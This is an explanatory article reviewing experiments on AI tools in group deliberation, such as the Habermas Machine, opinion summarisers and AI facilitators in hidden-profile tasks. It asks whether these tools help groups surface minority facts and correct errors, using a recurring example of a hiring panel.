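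The partners of these users rated the conversation about 4 percentage points higher on qualities such as feeling understood. Both people also became more willing to let political opponents express their views. Neither person's opinion on gun laws changed more than it did in ordinary conversations. The benefits had disappeared when researchers followed up nearly three months later.

The tool was meant to soften tone, and the messages stayed on the same topics. However, the versions people accepted also contained more hedges, such as "perhaps", and more words of agreement. The researchers didn't test whether partners could still tell how strongly the user felt, so the tool may have softened positions too.

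Heide-Jørgensen, Eady and Rasmussen (2025), in *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate*, varied these elements separately. They used an AI model to write political messages that differed in tone, willingness to compromise and whether they gave reasons, and studied how people in the US and UK replied. Each element affected the quality of the replies. Together they made a high-quality reply about 1.6 to 2 times as likely and made people more open to other views, again without changing their political attitudes. This suggests that Ruth could get a better hearing by being civil and explaining how she knows about the suspension, without compromising on whether to hire Hall.

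Politer messages may also keep people who disagree in the same conversation. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation*, 711 people discussed controversial topics in groups of three or four. After each of four short rounds, they could stay in their group, join another or start a new one. Some had no AI help. Others received suggested messages from GPT-4o that either argued firmly for the user's view or also considered the other members' views and looked for common ground.

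The researchers measured segregation as the correlation between the opinions of people in the same group. When the AI's suggestions took account of other members' views, segregation fell by 0.135 on a scale from −1 to 1, a significantly better result than without AI. Suggestions that only argued for the user's view didn't reduce segregation. An on-screen instruction to acknowledge others' points and be cooperative didn't either, so people seem to have needed help with the wording as well as the advice.

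This benefit could matter for error correction, since groups that begin divided find more of their mistakes than groups that begin unanimous. But these discussions had no correct answers, and only 6.4% of participants changed their stance at any point. The study tested a softer tone and a search for common ground together, and didn't check whether readers could still tell what each person's position was. It also applies less directly to a hiring panel, where a member who feels unwelcome can't simply join another panel and is more likely to stay and say less.

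In the groups that looked for common ground, the AI wrote about 37% of the messages, and participants wrote fewer of their own than people without AI did. Across both versions, people sent 96% of the suggestions they used without changing a word. This may do little harm on questions of opinion, but it would matter more in a hidden-profile task. If Ruth kept accepting suggestions from an assistant that didn't know about the suspension, she might never mention it.

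## AI that drafts a group's joint statement

When an assistant polishes Ruth's message, her colleagues can still write back and ask what she means. An AI that merges everyone's views into a joint statement can have more influence, because that statement may be all that members read of each other's opinions.

The best-known system of this kind is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind built to help small groups find common ground on political questions. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who, as the designers read him, held that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions will agree. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments that tested the system with 5,734 people in the UK.

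### How the Habermas Machine works

A group usually has five members and spends about 15 minutes on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The members never talk to each other. The process goes as follows:

1. Each member has five minutes to write a private opinion, which averages 65 words.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and writes many candidate group statements.
3. Another model, the *personalised reward model*, predicts from each member's opinion how that member would rank the candidates.
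4. The system treats these predicted rankings as votes in an election and keeps the winner.
5. The members rank several of these winners themselves, and a real election picks one.
6. Each member privately writes a critique of the chosen statement.
7. The system writes revised statements that take account of the critiques, and the members rank those too.
8. The members say whether they prefer the initial winner or the revised one.

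Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, add that the system drafts 16 candidate statements for each simulated election and that members choose among four winners. All the elections use the Schulze method, which compares candidates in pairs. A statement that beats every other statement head to head always wins, and near-identical statements don't split the vote.

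DeepMind trained the writing model on statements that participants in earlier groups had rated highly, and the reward model on those participants' rankings. This training favors statements that members will endorse, which are not necessarily the most informative ones.

On the hiring panel, Ruth would write that the board had suspended Hall's licence, and the other three would praise his interview. The reward model would then have to predict whether those three would like a statement that mentions the suspension, using opinions they wrote before they knew about it. It might well predict that they prefer a statement that omits the suspension, although all three would want to know about it. Ruth could repeat the fact in her critique, but her colleagues would learn of it only if a later statement included it.

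### What the experiments found

To compare the machine with people, the researchers put 439 participants into 75 groups and made one member of each group the mediator. The mediators had some training in writing group statements and could earn a generous bonus for each one the group preferred. The other members preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. This lead is modest, given that the mediators were amateurs and had no chance to revise their statements after critiques. The machine wrote longer statements (126 words on average, against 105), but members still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length.

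The researchers also asked 155 outsiders to rate the statements. The outsiders rated the machine's statements as clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view. Their ratings showed no significant difference in whether the statements included the minority's view.

Critiques made the statements more popular. Members preferred the revised statement to the initial one about two-thirds of the time. People might like a statement more just because they worked on it, so the researchers ran a separate experiment with 50 groups in which all the members wrote critiques. Members ranked statements that used their critiques above statements that did not.

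Tessler and colleagues tested whether the process left groups less divided by asking members before and after the session how far they agreed with a position on each question. They measured *group agreement* as the gap between the share of members on one side and the share on the other. In a group of five, a four-to-one split gives 60 percentage points (80% − 20%), and a three-to-two split gives 20.

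Agreement rose by about eight points on average. In a group of five, one person switching from the minority to the majority can add 40 points, so the average rise is about what one such switch in every five groups would produce. In one of the three main sets of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%. People's own reports also suggest a moderate effect. They said their view had moved closer to the group's in 30% of rounds and had not changed in 60%.

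In another 75 groups, members read and rated each other's opinions instead of group statements. Agreement didn't change, so seeing the others' views was not enough to bring people together. But those members couldn't discuss the question either, so the experiment doesn't show how the machine compares with an ordinary conversation. Views converged similarly in rounds where the human mediator's statement beat the machine's, which suggests that the joint statement matters more than whether a person or an AI writes it.

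### Agreement without a right answer

The questions, on topics such as the voting age, the minimum wage and Brexit, had no correct answers. The experiments therefore show that groups converged, but not whether a group that moved from a three-to-two split to a four-to-one split had corrected an error or made one.

The machine could either help or hurt a group's accuracy on factual questions. Members write their opinions before they know what anybody else thinks, so Ruth would mention the licence before finding out that she was alone. The experiments on conformity and on shared preferences suggest that this is valuable. But everybody then reads the same statement, so any slant in it reaches the whole group, as the central person's guess did in Becker and colleagues' experiment.

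The machine also doesn't check facts. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that ill-informed opinions may produce an ill-informed statement. They point out that other democratic procedures have the same weakness, although many add safeguards such as expert testimony.

The researchers left out expert testimony and fact-finding even when they ran a virtual citizens' assembly, in which 200 people chosen to represent the UK population discussed nine questions over three weeks. On five of the nine, opinion in the separate groups tended to shift in the same direction. For example, the share of participants who wanted fewer people in prison rose from 60% to 75%. Either good arguments or a slant in the AI's writing could produce this pattern. The researchers found no sign that groups with more slanted statements moved further, but because all the questions were political, they couldn't check whether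 the shifts brought anyone closer to the truth.

### How much weight minorities received

A system that maximises approval might ignore the smaller side. To test this, Tessler and colleagues used a program that turns each text into a list of 768 numbers, with similar numbers for texts with similar meanings. They used these numbers to place each opinion and group statement on a line from "disagree" to "agree". These scores correlated at 0.64 with the positions people reported, so they capture much of a person's stance but far from all of it.

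The researchers next estimated which weighting of the majority's and minority's scores best reproduced the group statement's score. On average, the minority made up 29% of a group. In the initial statements, the minority's weight was 0.29, in proportion to its size. After the critiques, it rose to 0.36.

Suppose the majority's opinions score 1 and the minority's score −1. If the minority's opinions have a weight of 0.29, the statement scores 0.71 − 0.29 = 0.42. If they have a weight of 0.36, it scores 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28. The revised statement still leans towards the majority, but less than the relative sizes of the two sides would justify.

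This is good evidence that the machine doesn't usually give the minority's position too little weight. It is weaker evidence that a particular objection reaches the final statement, because the score measures only how far a text leans to one side. The sentence "Hall is a strong candidate, though some of us have reservations" might give Ruth's view its full weight or more, but it doesn't mention the licence. Such a sentence may be a fair compromise on a question about values, but in the panel's case it would soften Ruth's position and leave out the one fact that matters.

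People's opinions also moved more towards the majority than the statements did. In the main experiments, the side that began as the majority gained members in 29% to 32% of rounds, and the minority gained members in 20% to 26%. The cause isn't clear, since groups that read more majority-leaning statements didn't move further towards the majority. This drift helps if majorities are usually right, but it would do harm in a hidden-profile task, where most members start out wrong.

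Chooi and colleagues also point out that 0.36 is an average. A minority in a particular group is not guaranteed any influence, because the Schulze method lets a slight majority override everyone else. The researchers propose a *proportional veto*, which lets any set of members block a share of the candidates roughly equal to their share of the group. Ruth is a quarter of the panel, so with 16 candidates she could rule out the three she liked least, whatever her colleagues thought of them.

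The researchers tested voting methods on opinions and preferences that ChatGPT generated for imaginary people. The Schulze method sometimes chose statements that such a veto would have excluded by a wide margin. Statements that an AI wrote to find common ground did well, but much worse when the AI was poorly matched to the population.

A veto would help Ruth only if enough of the draft statements mentioned the suspension. If all 16 left it out, she could block the three most enthusiastic about Hall and the panel would still not hear about his licence. A mistaken member would have the same power, which is fair but does not make the result more accurate.

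### What the designers have said since

In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) say that the original design "deliberately bracketed" the quality of the information behind people's opinions and concentrated on combining the opinions fairly. They suggest that an AI could brief participants from vetted sources before they write, or help them find sources when they dispute each other's factual claims. They also warn that such an AI might unfairly silence minority views in the name of better information.

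The essay identifies where unfairness could enter. The writing model avoids offering the same candidate statement twice, but nothing else makes its candidates diverse, so voters may find that none represents them. The reward model may predict rankings less accurately for people who express themselves less clearly or don't write in standard English. The designers could show members their predicted rankings and let them correct mistakes. On the panel, Hall's supporters could then say that they do want to read about problems with his licence. The designers could also change how the system counts votes, for instance by giving more weight to the member who dissents most.

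The experiments involved at most five people at a time. Tessler and colleagues also warn that a machine seeking endorsement from thousands might produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance", so they propose working in layers. A thousand residents could sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and each table would agree on a statement. The machine would then combine the statements from ten tables at a time, and finally combine the ten results.

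They like this plan partly because people could inspect the statements at each level. But an objection that only one resident raises would have to survive three rounds of merging. If it had a 60% chance of surviving each round (an invented figure), it would reach the final text about 22% of the time (0.6³). Inspection would help only if somebody checked the early statements for objections missing from the later ones.

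### Summaries of hundreds of opinions

Governments and companies that collect many opinions often want a summary rather than a statement for people to endorse. The evidence on minority views is less encouraging for summaries. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 AI models on this task. The researchers collected 3,000 written opinions from Americans, 300 on each of ten questions, and had five of the models summarise them. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion and then rated one of the summaries on measures including *representativeness*, or how well it captured their own view.

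The researchers used these ratings to train a small model as a judge, then had it score all 18 summarisers from 0 to 1. The judge's scores correlated only moderately with people's, at about 0.48, but for the best general-purpose AI model they tried as a judge, the correlation was about 0.20.

They looked at minority views on two questions, one about tariffs and the other about how AI has changed people's lives. For each, they collected 1,000 new opinions and identified minorities in two ways:

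- **By self-report.** They asked people whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans, and counted those who said yes. Summaries represented these people less well in every model, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI.
- **By unusual content.** They sorted the opinions by stance or topic and used a program to find the roughly 10% in each set that were least like their neighbours. Most models represented these opinions less well too, by an average of 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI.

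These gaps are small on a scale from 0 to 1 but not trivial, because the best and worst of the 18 models differed by no more than about 0.1 on representativeness.

A small set of opinions might score lower just because it is small. To check, the researchers drew random sets of the same size as the minority and compared them with the remaining opinions. The gap was only 0.001 to 0.002, so the minority's size doesn't explain the result.

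Other explanations are possible. People who considered themselves a minority often wrote vaguely or expressed uncertainty, for instance by saying they needed more data before judging the tariffs. Such opinions are hard to capture in any summary. The judge may also be less accurate with unusual opinions, since it was trained mostly on ordinary ones.

A summary of 1,000 opinions can reasonably leave out some unusual ones, such as the one from somebody who used AI to help brew kombucha, a fermented tea. But a program that measures how rare an opinion is would rate an objection like Ruth's much the same, because it would be a reason that nobody else gave on a topic that everybody discussed.

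Better instructions may reduce the gap. Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025), in *REFER*, found that AI models summarised opinions more fairly when prompts encouraged reasoning with frequencies, such as "30 out of 100 people". The benefit was greater in larger models. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) reports that this approach is less reliable in smaller models, which may fail to work out the frequencies.

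Representing views in proportion to their support is a sensible aim for a summary of what the public wants, but a poor one for catching mistakes, because the importance of a fact doesn't depend on how many people know it. If 1,000 hospital employees commented on Hall's appointment and one of them knew about the suspension, a proportional summary would give that comment a thousandth of the space.

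### Why the two results differ

The Habermas Machine gave minorities at least their share, while the summaries gave them less attention than other people. The studies don't contradict each other, because they differ in almost every respect that matters:

| | Habermas Machine | Opinion summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions combined | Usually 5 | 1,000 in the tests of minority views |
| Who counts as a minority | Members on the smaller side of the question | People who say most Americans disagree with them, or whose opinions have unusual content |
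| What the researchers measured | How far the text leans to each side | How well the text captures each person's opinion |
| Can people respond before the text is final? | Yes, with critiques and votes | No |
| Result for minorities | In proportion at first, then more than that | Less well represented than others |

The different definitions of a minority could by themselves produce different results. If most people support tariffs, somebody who supports them for a reason nobody else has thought of is in the majority by position, but in the minority if the test is unusual content. A text could support tariffs and still leave out that person's reason. The measure for summaries is more relevant to error correction, because a group usually learns from the reason and not from the vote.

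Group size probably matters as well. A 126-word statement has room for something from each of five 65-word opinions, but not from each of 1,000. Platforms such as Polis partly avoid this problem by publishing many statements instead of one.

The most useful difference in practice may be that the Habermas Machine let participants respond to a draft. It gave minorities extra weight only after they had read the draft and criticized it. Most meeting recaps go out without that step. If Ruth's panel had ten minutes to comment on the recap before it reached the hospital director, she could at least point out that it omitted her objection. No study has yet compared summaries of the same discussion with and without a comment step to see whether facts raised by the minority stay in.

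### Objections about legitimacy

Some critics of the Habermas Machine object to its purpose more than its performance. *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (Palomo Hernández, 2025) argues that the design treats agreement as a necessary result of deliberation, so a discussion that ends in open disagreement counts as a failure. Palomo Hernández says this misreads Habermas, who thought people should be open to agreement but called consensus itself "unattainable". Habermas also thought any decision might be wrong and must stay open to challenge, but the machine presents its final statement as the end of the process.

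Palomo Hernández also objects that participants never argue with each other. They write opinions and rate texts in private, and the machine drafts the joint statement. In the experiments they didn't choose the questions, which an AI generated and the researchers vetted. The article examines only what DeepMind has published about the design, since the machine was not available to the public.

HennyGe Wichers takes up this criticism in *Democracy Needs Friction To Function*, an essay for the magazine Noema. Wichers notes that convergence was both the machine's goal and the evidence that it worked, so the designers had decided what democracy is for before anybody took part. Wichers follows the philosopher Isaiah Berlin in arguing that some values, such as liberty and equality, really do conflict, and that democracy should manage these conflicts without pretending to end them.

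Wichers distinguishes AI tools that supply material for political conflict from tools that replace it, and doesn't reject AI in politics altogether. The essay's example of the first kind is a chatbot that the Japanese party Team Mirai used before an election. It answered more than 38,000 questions from voters and collected over 6,000 suggestions. The party then had to decide which concerns to represent, and voters could reject its choices by voting against it.

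The designers have a reasonable reply to part of this. Members can criticise every statement and vote on it, and Tessler and colleagues write in the 2026 essay that the machine's texts are non-binding proposals for people to approve or reject. A statement can also record a disagreement, such as "the group agrees on X but disagrees on Y", so members who endorse it may only be accepting it as a fair account of everyone's views. And in the experiments most groups remained divided after using the machine, which would be unlikely if it forced people to agree.

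The reply is less convincing about the choice of goal. A statement that sets out a disagreement wins only if members rank it, or are predicted to rank it, above one that smooths the disagreement over. Members vote only among statements, so they have no way to decide that the group would do better without one.

### Objections about accuracy

A process can be legitimate and still miss mistakes, or catch them without being legitimate. If an AI looked up Hall in the licensing register and cancelled his appointment without asking the panel, it would correct the panel's error, but the members could fairly complain that they had lost control of the decision. If all four members voted freely for a statement that left out the suspension, the panel might meet every democratic requirement and still appoint a pharmacist without a licence.

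Palomo Hernández and Wichers object mostly on grounds of legitimacy, and those objections would hold even if the AI always found the right answer. They also apply more to governments than to hiring panels, which usually have to agree on a candidate. However, two of the objections also concern accuracy.

One is the absence of argument. In the airline-pilot experiment, lone supporters of the best candidate often succeeded because the others added good points that the supporter had never seen. Private critiques could supply some of these points. If the statement mentioned Ruth's warning, a colleague might write that it explains the gap in Hall's employment record. But the colleague couldn't question Ruth directly, and each exchange would take another round of writing and voting. The experiments allowed only one round of critiques.

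People may also examine an AI-drafted statement less critically if they think it is neutral. Henrik Skaug Sætra, a philosopher of technology, notes in Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* that participants tended to see the machine's statements as less biased than those of human mediators. Sætra worries that the machine could become a "consensus machine". Less scrutiny would weaken error correction even if the statements were fair, because members would be less likely to notice what was missing. The effect is plausible, but Sætra offers no data on it. Participants' critiques suggest that they did examine the statements, at least when the researchers asked them to.

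An AI can also help people prepare for a discussion without replacing it. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Revel, 2026) reports an experiment with 391 small groups in which some participants thought through their views with a chatbot before debating each other. Their discussions scored higher for quality than those of people who had reflected alone or not at all, especially in groups that disagreed. The score reflects things such as how well people justified their arguments and how much they respected opposing ones, but not whether the group reached the right answer.

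## AI facilitators in live discussions

People who talk to each other can question an objection as soon as somebody raises it. An AI facilitator can encourage this by asking a silent member what she knows, listing the points made so far, or arguing against a choice the group reached too quickly. Two recent experiments tested such facilitators on hidden-profile tasks, in which members must pool information that only some of them hold to find the right answer. The AI did not improve decisions in one experiment, but in the other it raised the share of groups that agreed on the right answer from a third to more than half.

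### More facts but no better decisions

In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026), 281 groups of five people had ten minutes in a text chat to choose which of three invented cities should host an international sporting event. There were ten facts about each city, such as friendly residents or high humidity. If each good fact counts as +1 and each bad one as −1, the best city, Eldoron, scores 6, Myloria scores 2 and Cragnio scores 0. The researchers divided the facts so that Myloria scored highest on every member's own sheet.

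Some groups had no help, and some first read a short message encouraging everyone to share what they knew. Others had a facilitator, either a sixth participant or OpenAI's GPT-4o. The human and AI facilitators were both told to hear from everyone and keep a tally of pros and cons, and neither knew anything about the cities. The AI posted every 90 seconds and whenever a member addressed it.

| Facilitation | Every member added a new fact | Facts mentioned favoured Eldoron | Group chose Eldoron |
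|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 60% | 31% |
| Message | 44% | 48% | 21% |
| Human | 47% | 47% | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 63% | 23% |

Groups with the AI facilitator mentioned 2.9 more of the 30 facts than groups without help, in about the same number of messages. The most talkative members shared no more than before, so the gain seems to have come from people who would otherwise have added nothing new. The AI addressed a particular member in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for the human facilitators. Some participants said this got quiet people talking, while one felt "singled out".

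But the extra facts did not lead to better decisions. The differences in the last column could easily be due to chance (p = .42). A large benefit also looks unlikely, since a rough 95% confidence interval for the AI's effect runs from 23 percentage points worse than no help to 6 points better.

In 63% of the AI's groups, members mentioned enough facts for an accurate tally to put Eldoron ahead, yet only 23% of the groups chose it, so a lack of facts was not the main obstacle. Facts about Myloria were more strongly linked to the final choice than facts about Eldoron. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that members kept interpreting new information in favour of the city they had liked at the start, although the experiment can't confirm this.

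These groups rarely ended in open disagreement. After the discussion, each member reported what the group had decided, and in 254 of the 281 groups all the answers matched. Only about 74 groups chose Eldoron, the correct city, so at least 180 (64%) ended with every member naming the same wrong city.

### A facilitator that argues against early agreement

In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) had 138 groups of three strangers choose a professor from candidates A, B and C. The university had supposedly rated each candidate as average, good or exceptional on ten criteria, such as teaching and funding. The researchers told participants that the best candidate was the one rated exceptional on the most criteria. This was A, with four, while B and C had three each.

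All three members saw the ratings on four criteria, and each saw ratings on two more that the others couldn't see. One member's sheet favoured A, another's favoured B and the third's favoured C. They talked by text for at least five minutes and then voted separately. Each earned a $1.50 bonus if all three voted for A.

A third of the groups had no AI. In another third, OpenAI's GPT-5 posted messages to the whole group. In the rest, each member had a private facilitator whose messages the others couldn't see. Whenever somebody wrote something, one copy of GPT-5 scored three possible interventions from 0 to 100 for how much they would help: a summary, a prompt to a quiet member, or an argument for an alternative to the emerging favourite. If the highest score was above 70, another copy wrote the message. The AI had access to a rating only after a member mentioned it.

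Without AI, 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) voted unanimously for A. With each kind of AI facilitator, 26 of 46 did (56.5%). The difference is statistically significant for each kind (p = .022), and the evidence is stronger when the two are combined (p = .009).

Groups with a facilitator were more accurate, and their members also sent nearly 60% more messages agreeing with a choice, after adjusting for how much they talked. This suggests that more agreement does not always mean less error correction.

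However, the result doesn't show that milder disagreement helps, because the AI didn't reword anyone's objections and it added an opposing argument when a group agreed quickly. Most members saw at least one of these arguments (76% with the shared facilitator and 56% with private ones). Because every facilitator could use all three interventions, the experiment can't show which of them helped.

### How much of the gain was greater agreement

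A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for A, so an AI could have raised the score just by helping groups agree.

Córdova and colleagues report that the odds of a unanimous vote, for any candidate, were 4.11 times as high with private facilitators as without AI, and 4.75 times as high with the shared one. The following counts reproduce those odds ratios and their confidence intervals:

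| Final vote | No AI | Private AI | Shared AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous and right | 15 | 26 | 26 |
| Unanimous and wrong | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| Split | 23 | 9 | 8 |

The share of groups that were unanimous and wrong was 17% without AI, 24% with private facilitators and 26% with the shared facilitator. With so few groups, that increase could easily be due to chance.

Unanimous groups were right 65% of the time without AI, and 70% or 68% of the time with it. If those with AI had also been right 65% of the time, they would still have made 24 or 25 correct decisions instead of 26. Most of the improvement therefore came from more groups being unanimous.

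The improvement still has some value. With private facilitators, 14 more groups reached a unanimous decision than with no AI, of which 11 were right and 3 were wrong. With the shared facilitator, 15 more did, of which 11 were right. If the AI had pushed undecided groups towards a candidate at random, only about five of those extra agreements would have been right. Most likely, the AI helped more groups finish the task, and their agreements were about as reliable as those of groups that had finished without help.

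Whether this counts as better error correction depends partly on what a split vote means. If a panel has to agree before appointing anybody, a split is a failure. If it decides by majority, between 15 and 38 of the 46 groups without AI would have appointed A, depending on how the 23 split groups divided, compared with between 26 and 35 groups with private facilitators. A majority rule could therefore shrink or even reverse the AI's advantage.

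A split vote can also warn whoever has to act on a decision. Among the groups that failed to agree on A, 74% of those without AI were split, compared with 45% of those with private facilitators and 40% of those with the shared one. A dean who received only the votes would have seen fewer failures from groups with a facilitator, but also fewer signs of doubt when they did fail. The bonus may have contributed by discouraging dissent, because a member who voted against the other two was certain to earn nothing extra. In a real panel, a dissenting vote might at least lead somebody to check the decision.

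Some groups also seem to have agreed before they had seen enough evidence. Córdova and colleagues used each member's own sheet and everything the group had mentioned to work out how many members could see that A was clearly ahead. With AI, 25 of the 52 correct decisions came from groups where at most one member could see this, compared with 6 of 15 without AI. Members of these groups may have trusted another member who backed A.

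Groups with private facilitators are the clearest example. On average they mentioned 1.9 of the hidden facts about A, hardly more than the 1.7 mentioned by groups without AI. Groups with the shared facilitator mentioned 2.3, but both kinds of facilitated group chose A equally often. Córdova and colleagues suggest that a private facilitator can repeat facts its user has heard but discounted because they count against her favourite. That might help a group use its information better, but the experiment did not test this.

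### Why the two experiments may differ

Groups without AI did about equally well in both experiments, but the experiments differed in many other ways:

| | Alsobay and colleagues | Córdova and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Group size | 5 | 3 |
| Option each member's information favoured | The same wrong one | A different one for each member |
| How to find the best option | Weigh good and bad facts | Count exceptional ratings |
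| When the AI spoke | Every 90 seconds, or when addressed | When it judged that a message would help |
| Did the AI argue against the favourite? | No | Yes |
| Model | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
| Correct without AI | 31% | 33% |
| Correct with AI | 23% | 57% |

No experiment has varied these features one at a time, so any explanation is an inference. The most plausible one is that the groups differed in what their members believed before they talked. In the city experiment, everybody had reason to prefer Myloria. In the professor experiment, each member's information favored a different candidate, so the members had reason to disagree and one of them already had evidence for the right choice. The airline-pilot groups of Schulz-Hardt and colleagues also did far better when they began divided and one member preferred the right candidate.

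As a result, the groups failed in different ways. In the city experiment, most of the groups that failed agreed on a wrong city. In the professor experiment, most of the groups that failed without AI split their votes. Summaries and prompts can help people who disagree reach a decision, but they may do little for people who have already settled on the wrong one.

The professor task also suited an AI better. Participants knew that they had to count exceptional ratings, and the AI's summaries listed those ratings for each candidate, so the answer was clear once the group had shared the facts. In the city experiment, members still had to decide how much a friendly population mattered compared with humid weather, and they could weigh such traits in favour of the city they preferred.

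GPT-5 had another advantage that a facilitator would often lack in practice. Its instructions left out the ratings but named criteria to ask about. Each private facilitator's list had only the four criteria that everybody could see and the two that its own user held. The shared facilitator's list had all ten and named the member who held each hidden one, so it could ask the right person about teaching. A facilitator on Ruth's hiring panel could do the same only if someone had put "licence" on its list. Otherwise, it would have to ask her whether she knew anything else about Hall, and she might not answer.

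The instruction to argue against early agreement may also have helped. GPT-4o had no such instruction, even though its groups probably needed it more. Differences between the models are a weaker explanation because nobody has compared them on the same task. Both models are also older than the best ones available now.

The hiring panel partly resembles both experiments. Like the people choosing a city, most of its members initially favour the same wrong option, but a single fact is enough to change the decision. GPT-4o was good at getting quiet people to say something new, which might be enough for this panel.

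### When a facilitator changes the decision but not the agreement

Many groups have to divide money or set priorities, and no record or scoring rule can show whether they chose correctly. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) studied 879 participants who allocated $7,200 in real donations. In each of three rounds, groups of three divided a budget among three charities. Members privately proposed a division, talked for five minutes, then proposed another.

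The first study compared three AI models. The second, with 225 groups, compared having no facilitator with using either of two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. One version mainly summarised the discussion. The other intervened when it detected particular problems, most often that members had agreed too early or without giving reasons.

Neither version significantly increased agreement. Agreement could hardly have risen, because the typical group scored 100 out of 100 after talking. All members had the same information about the charities, and the researchers had told them that closer agreement would give their group more influence over the real donations.

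The donations did change. The Global Fund for Women received 5.5 percentage points less from groups with the problem-spotting facilitator than from groups without AI, and 3.8 points less from those with the summariser. On a $1,000 budget, those differences are $55 and $38. These comparisons were exploratory, so the exact sizes need confirming.

Parisi and colleagues suspect from the transcripts that the AI often repeated one member's unusual proposal, which then became a starting point for everyone. If so, the facilitator made a minority view more visible rather than less. That would help the group if the unusual member was right and harm it if they were wrong. This experiment can't distinguish the two, because there is no correct amount to give to a charity. A researcher who measured only agreement would have concluded that the AI had no effect.

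Participants also overestimated how much the AI did for quiet members. Most preferred having a facilitator, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive. But when they rated each round separately, they felt about as heard with either facilitator (4.4 out of 5) as without one (4.5). With a facilitator, members' shares of the conversation were no more equal, and each group sent slightly fewer messages of its own (14 per round instead of 15).

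Counting messages is a crude way to measure inclusion. Ruth could send ten messages without mentioning the licence, when a single message about it could change the decision. Alsobay and colleagues counted new facts instead, and found that their facilitator got more people to contribute. Parisi and colleagues' groups had no hidden facts, so there was less to gain from drawing in a quiet member.

### Talking to a chatbot before the group meets

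An AI can also prepare members for a discussion and then stay out of it. In Revel's experiment, some participants spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked them to explain their view of a policy, separate what they knew from what they were assuming, and imagine how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing, and a third set watched an unrelated video. The participants then debated the policy in groups of three.

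The chatbot mainly affected when people reconsidered their positions. Before the debate, 30% of those who had talked to it changed their position at least slightly, compared with 23% of those who wrote alone and 17% of those who watched the video. The people who had watched the video caught up during the debate, and by the end all three groups had moved about equally far. The chatbot showed no sign of having pushed people in a particular direction.

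Reconsidering before they know what the others think may help people correct errors, because their judgements are still independent. The question about assumptions could also expose a mistake directly. If a chatbot had asked each member of the hiring panel what they knew about Hall and what they were only assuming, one of them might have noticed that nobody had checked his licence.

After the debate, the most opposed members of each group had moved 0.56 points closer together on a seven-point scale if they had used the chatbot, 0.45 if they had written alone and 0.37 if they had watched the video. The groups with the best-rated discussions also converged the most. Because the policies had no correct answers, we can't tell from these results whether the convergence was an improvement.

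The quality ratings are also open to bias because the same model, Google's Gemma 4, served as the chatbot and scored the debates. It may have favoured people who had picked up its way of arguing. The researchers compared a sample of its scores with scores given by people and by another model, and found good agreement. But the scores reward respect and attempts to build consensus, so Ruth's original message would lose marks for rudeness even though it contained the fact the panel needed.

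A larger project found that talking to a chatbot can make people's positions less extreme. *Beyond argumentation*, a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, reports two experiments with 5,000 participants on disputed American policies. An AI using "Socratic dialogue" asked people to state the arguments for their view. On a gun-control question, people with extreme positions moderated them more if they had this dialogue than if they wrote down their thoughts, used an AI to manage their emotions or had an AI correct their grammar. In the other experiment, which covered abortion, handguns and voter identification, people with extreme views also gave more to the other side's causes and endorsed fewer extreme comments.

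The paper's analysis of the conversations suggests that people moderated their views because they considered other perspectives. Their arguments did not improve, which is surprising if the aim was better reasoning. *Evaluating the impact of AI-powered reasoning in deliberative processes* (Braley, 2025), which appears to be the preregistration of the gun-control experiment, lists better arguments as the goal. Only some of the moderation lasted a month.

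This kind of moderation differs from softening of position because the participants changed their own minds, and a colleague reading their new view would understand it correctly. Adopting a more moderate view can still be a mistake if the original view was right. The effect was strongest among people who initially had little confidence in their opinion. In a hidden-profile task, that could include the one member whose facts point to the right answer, because she can't yet prove her case. Nobody has tested whether a Socratic chatbot makes such a person more likely to give way or helps her explain what she knows.

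### AI agents as members of the group

People can allow for a facilitator's special role, but an AI that takes part as an ordinary member may influence a group less visibly. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, using groups of 24 with different proportions of people and AI agents. In each of 40 rounds, the members split into random pairs, and both partners described the same abstract shape in one sentence, then saw each other's sentence. People earned more money when the two sentences were more alike, so groups gradually settled on a common description. People knew that a partner might be an AI but not which partners were.

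The researchers scored how similar the members' final descriptions were:

| Share of AI agents | Similarity of final descriptions |
|---|---|
| None | 0.70 |
| 12.5% (3 of 24) | 0.75 |
| 33.3% (8 of 24) | 0.53 |
| 50% (12 of 24) | 0.59 |
| 75% (18 of 24) | 0.73 |

Groups with a few agents and groups with many both agreed closely, but on different kinds of description. The group with three agents described the shape much as people would, with words such as "rabbit" and "sit". The group with 18 agents settled on words such as "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical". The six people in that group adopted the agents' way of describing the shape and were less happy with the result than people in the group with three agents.

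The agents did not need better arguments to achieve this. They were copies of one model, so their descriptions were similar from the start, and the agents changed their descriptions less than people did. A person who met a different agent in almost every round kept reading much the same sentence. People said they were less willing to adopt a description if they thought an AI had written it, but this reluctance disappeared in the group with 18 agents.

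The evidence is limited because only one group seems to have been tested at each share of agents. Two groups with the same share might have differed a good deal, so the dip in the middle of the table could be due to chance. Giving way also made sense in this game, since people earned money by matching their partners and no description was more correct than another. But someone choosing a pharmacist has a reason to hold out, because one pharmacist may be better than another.

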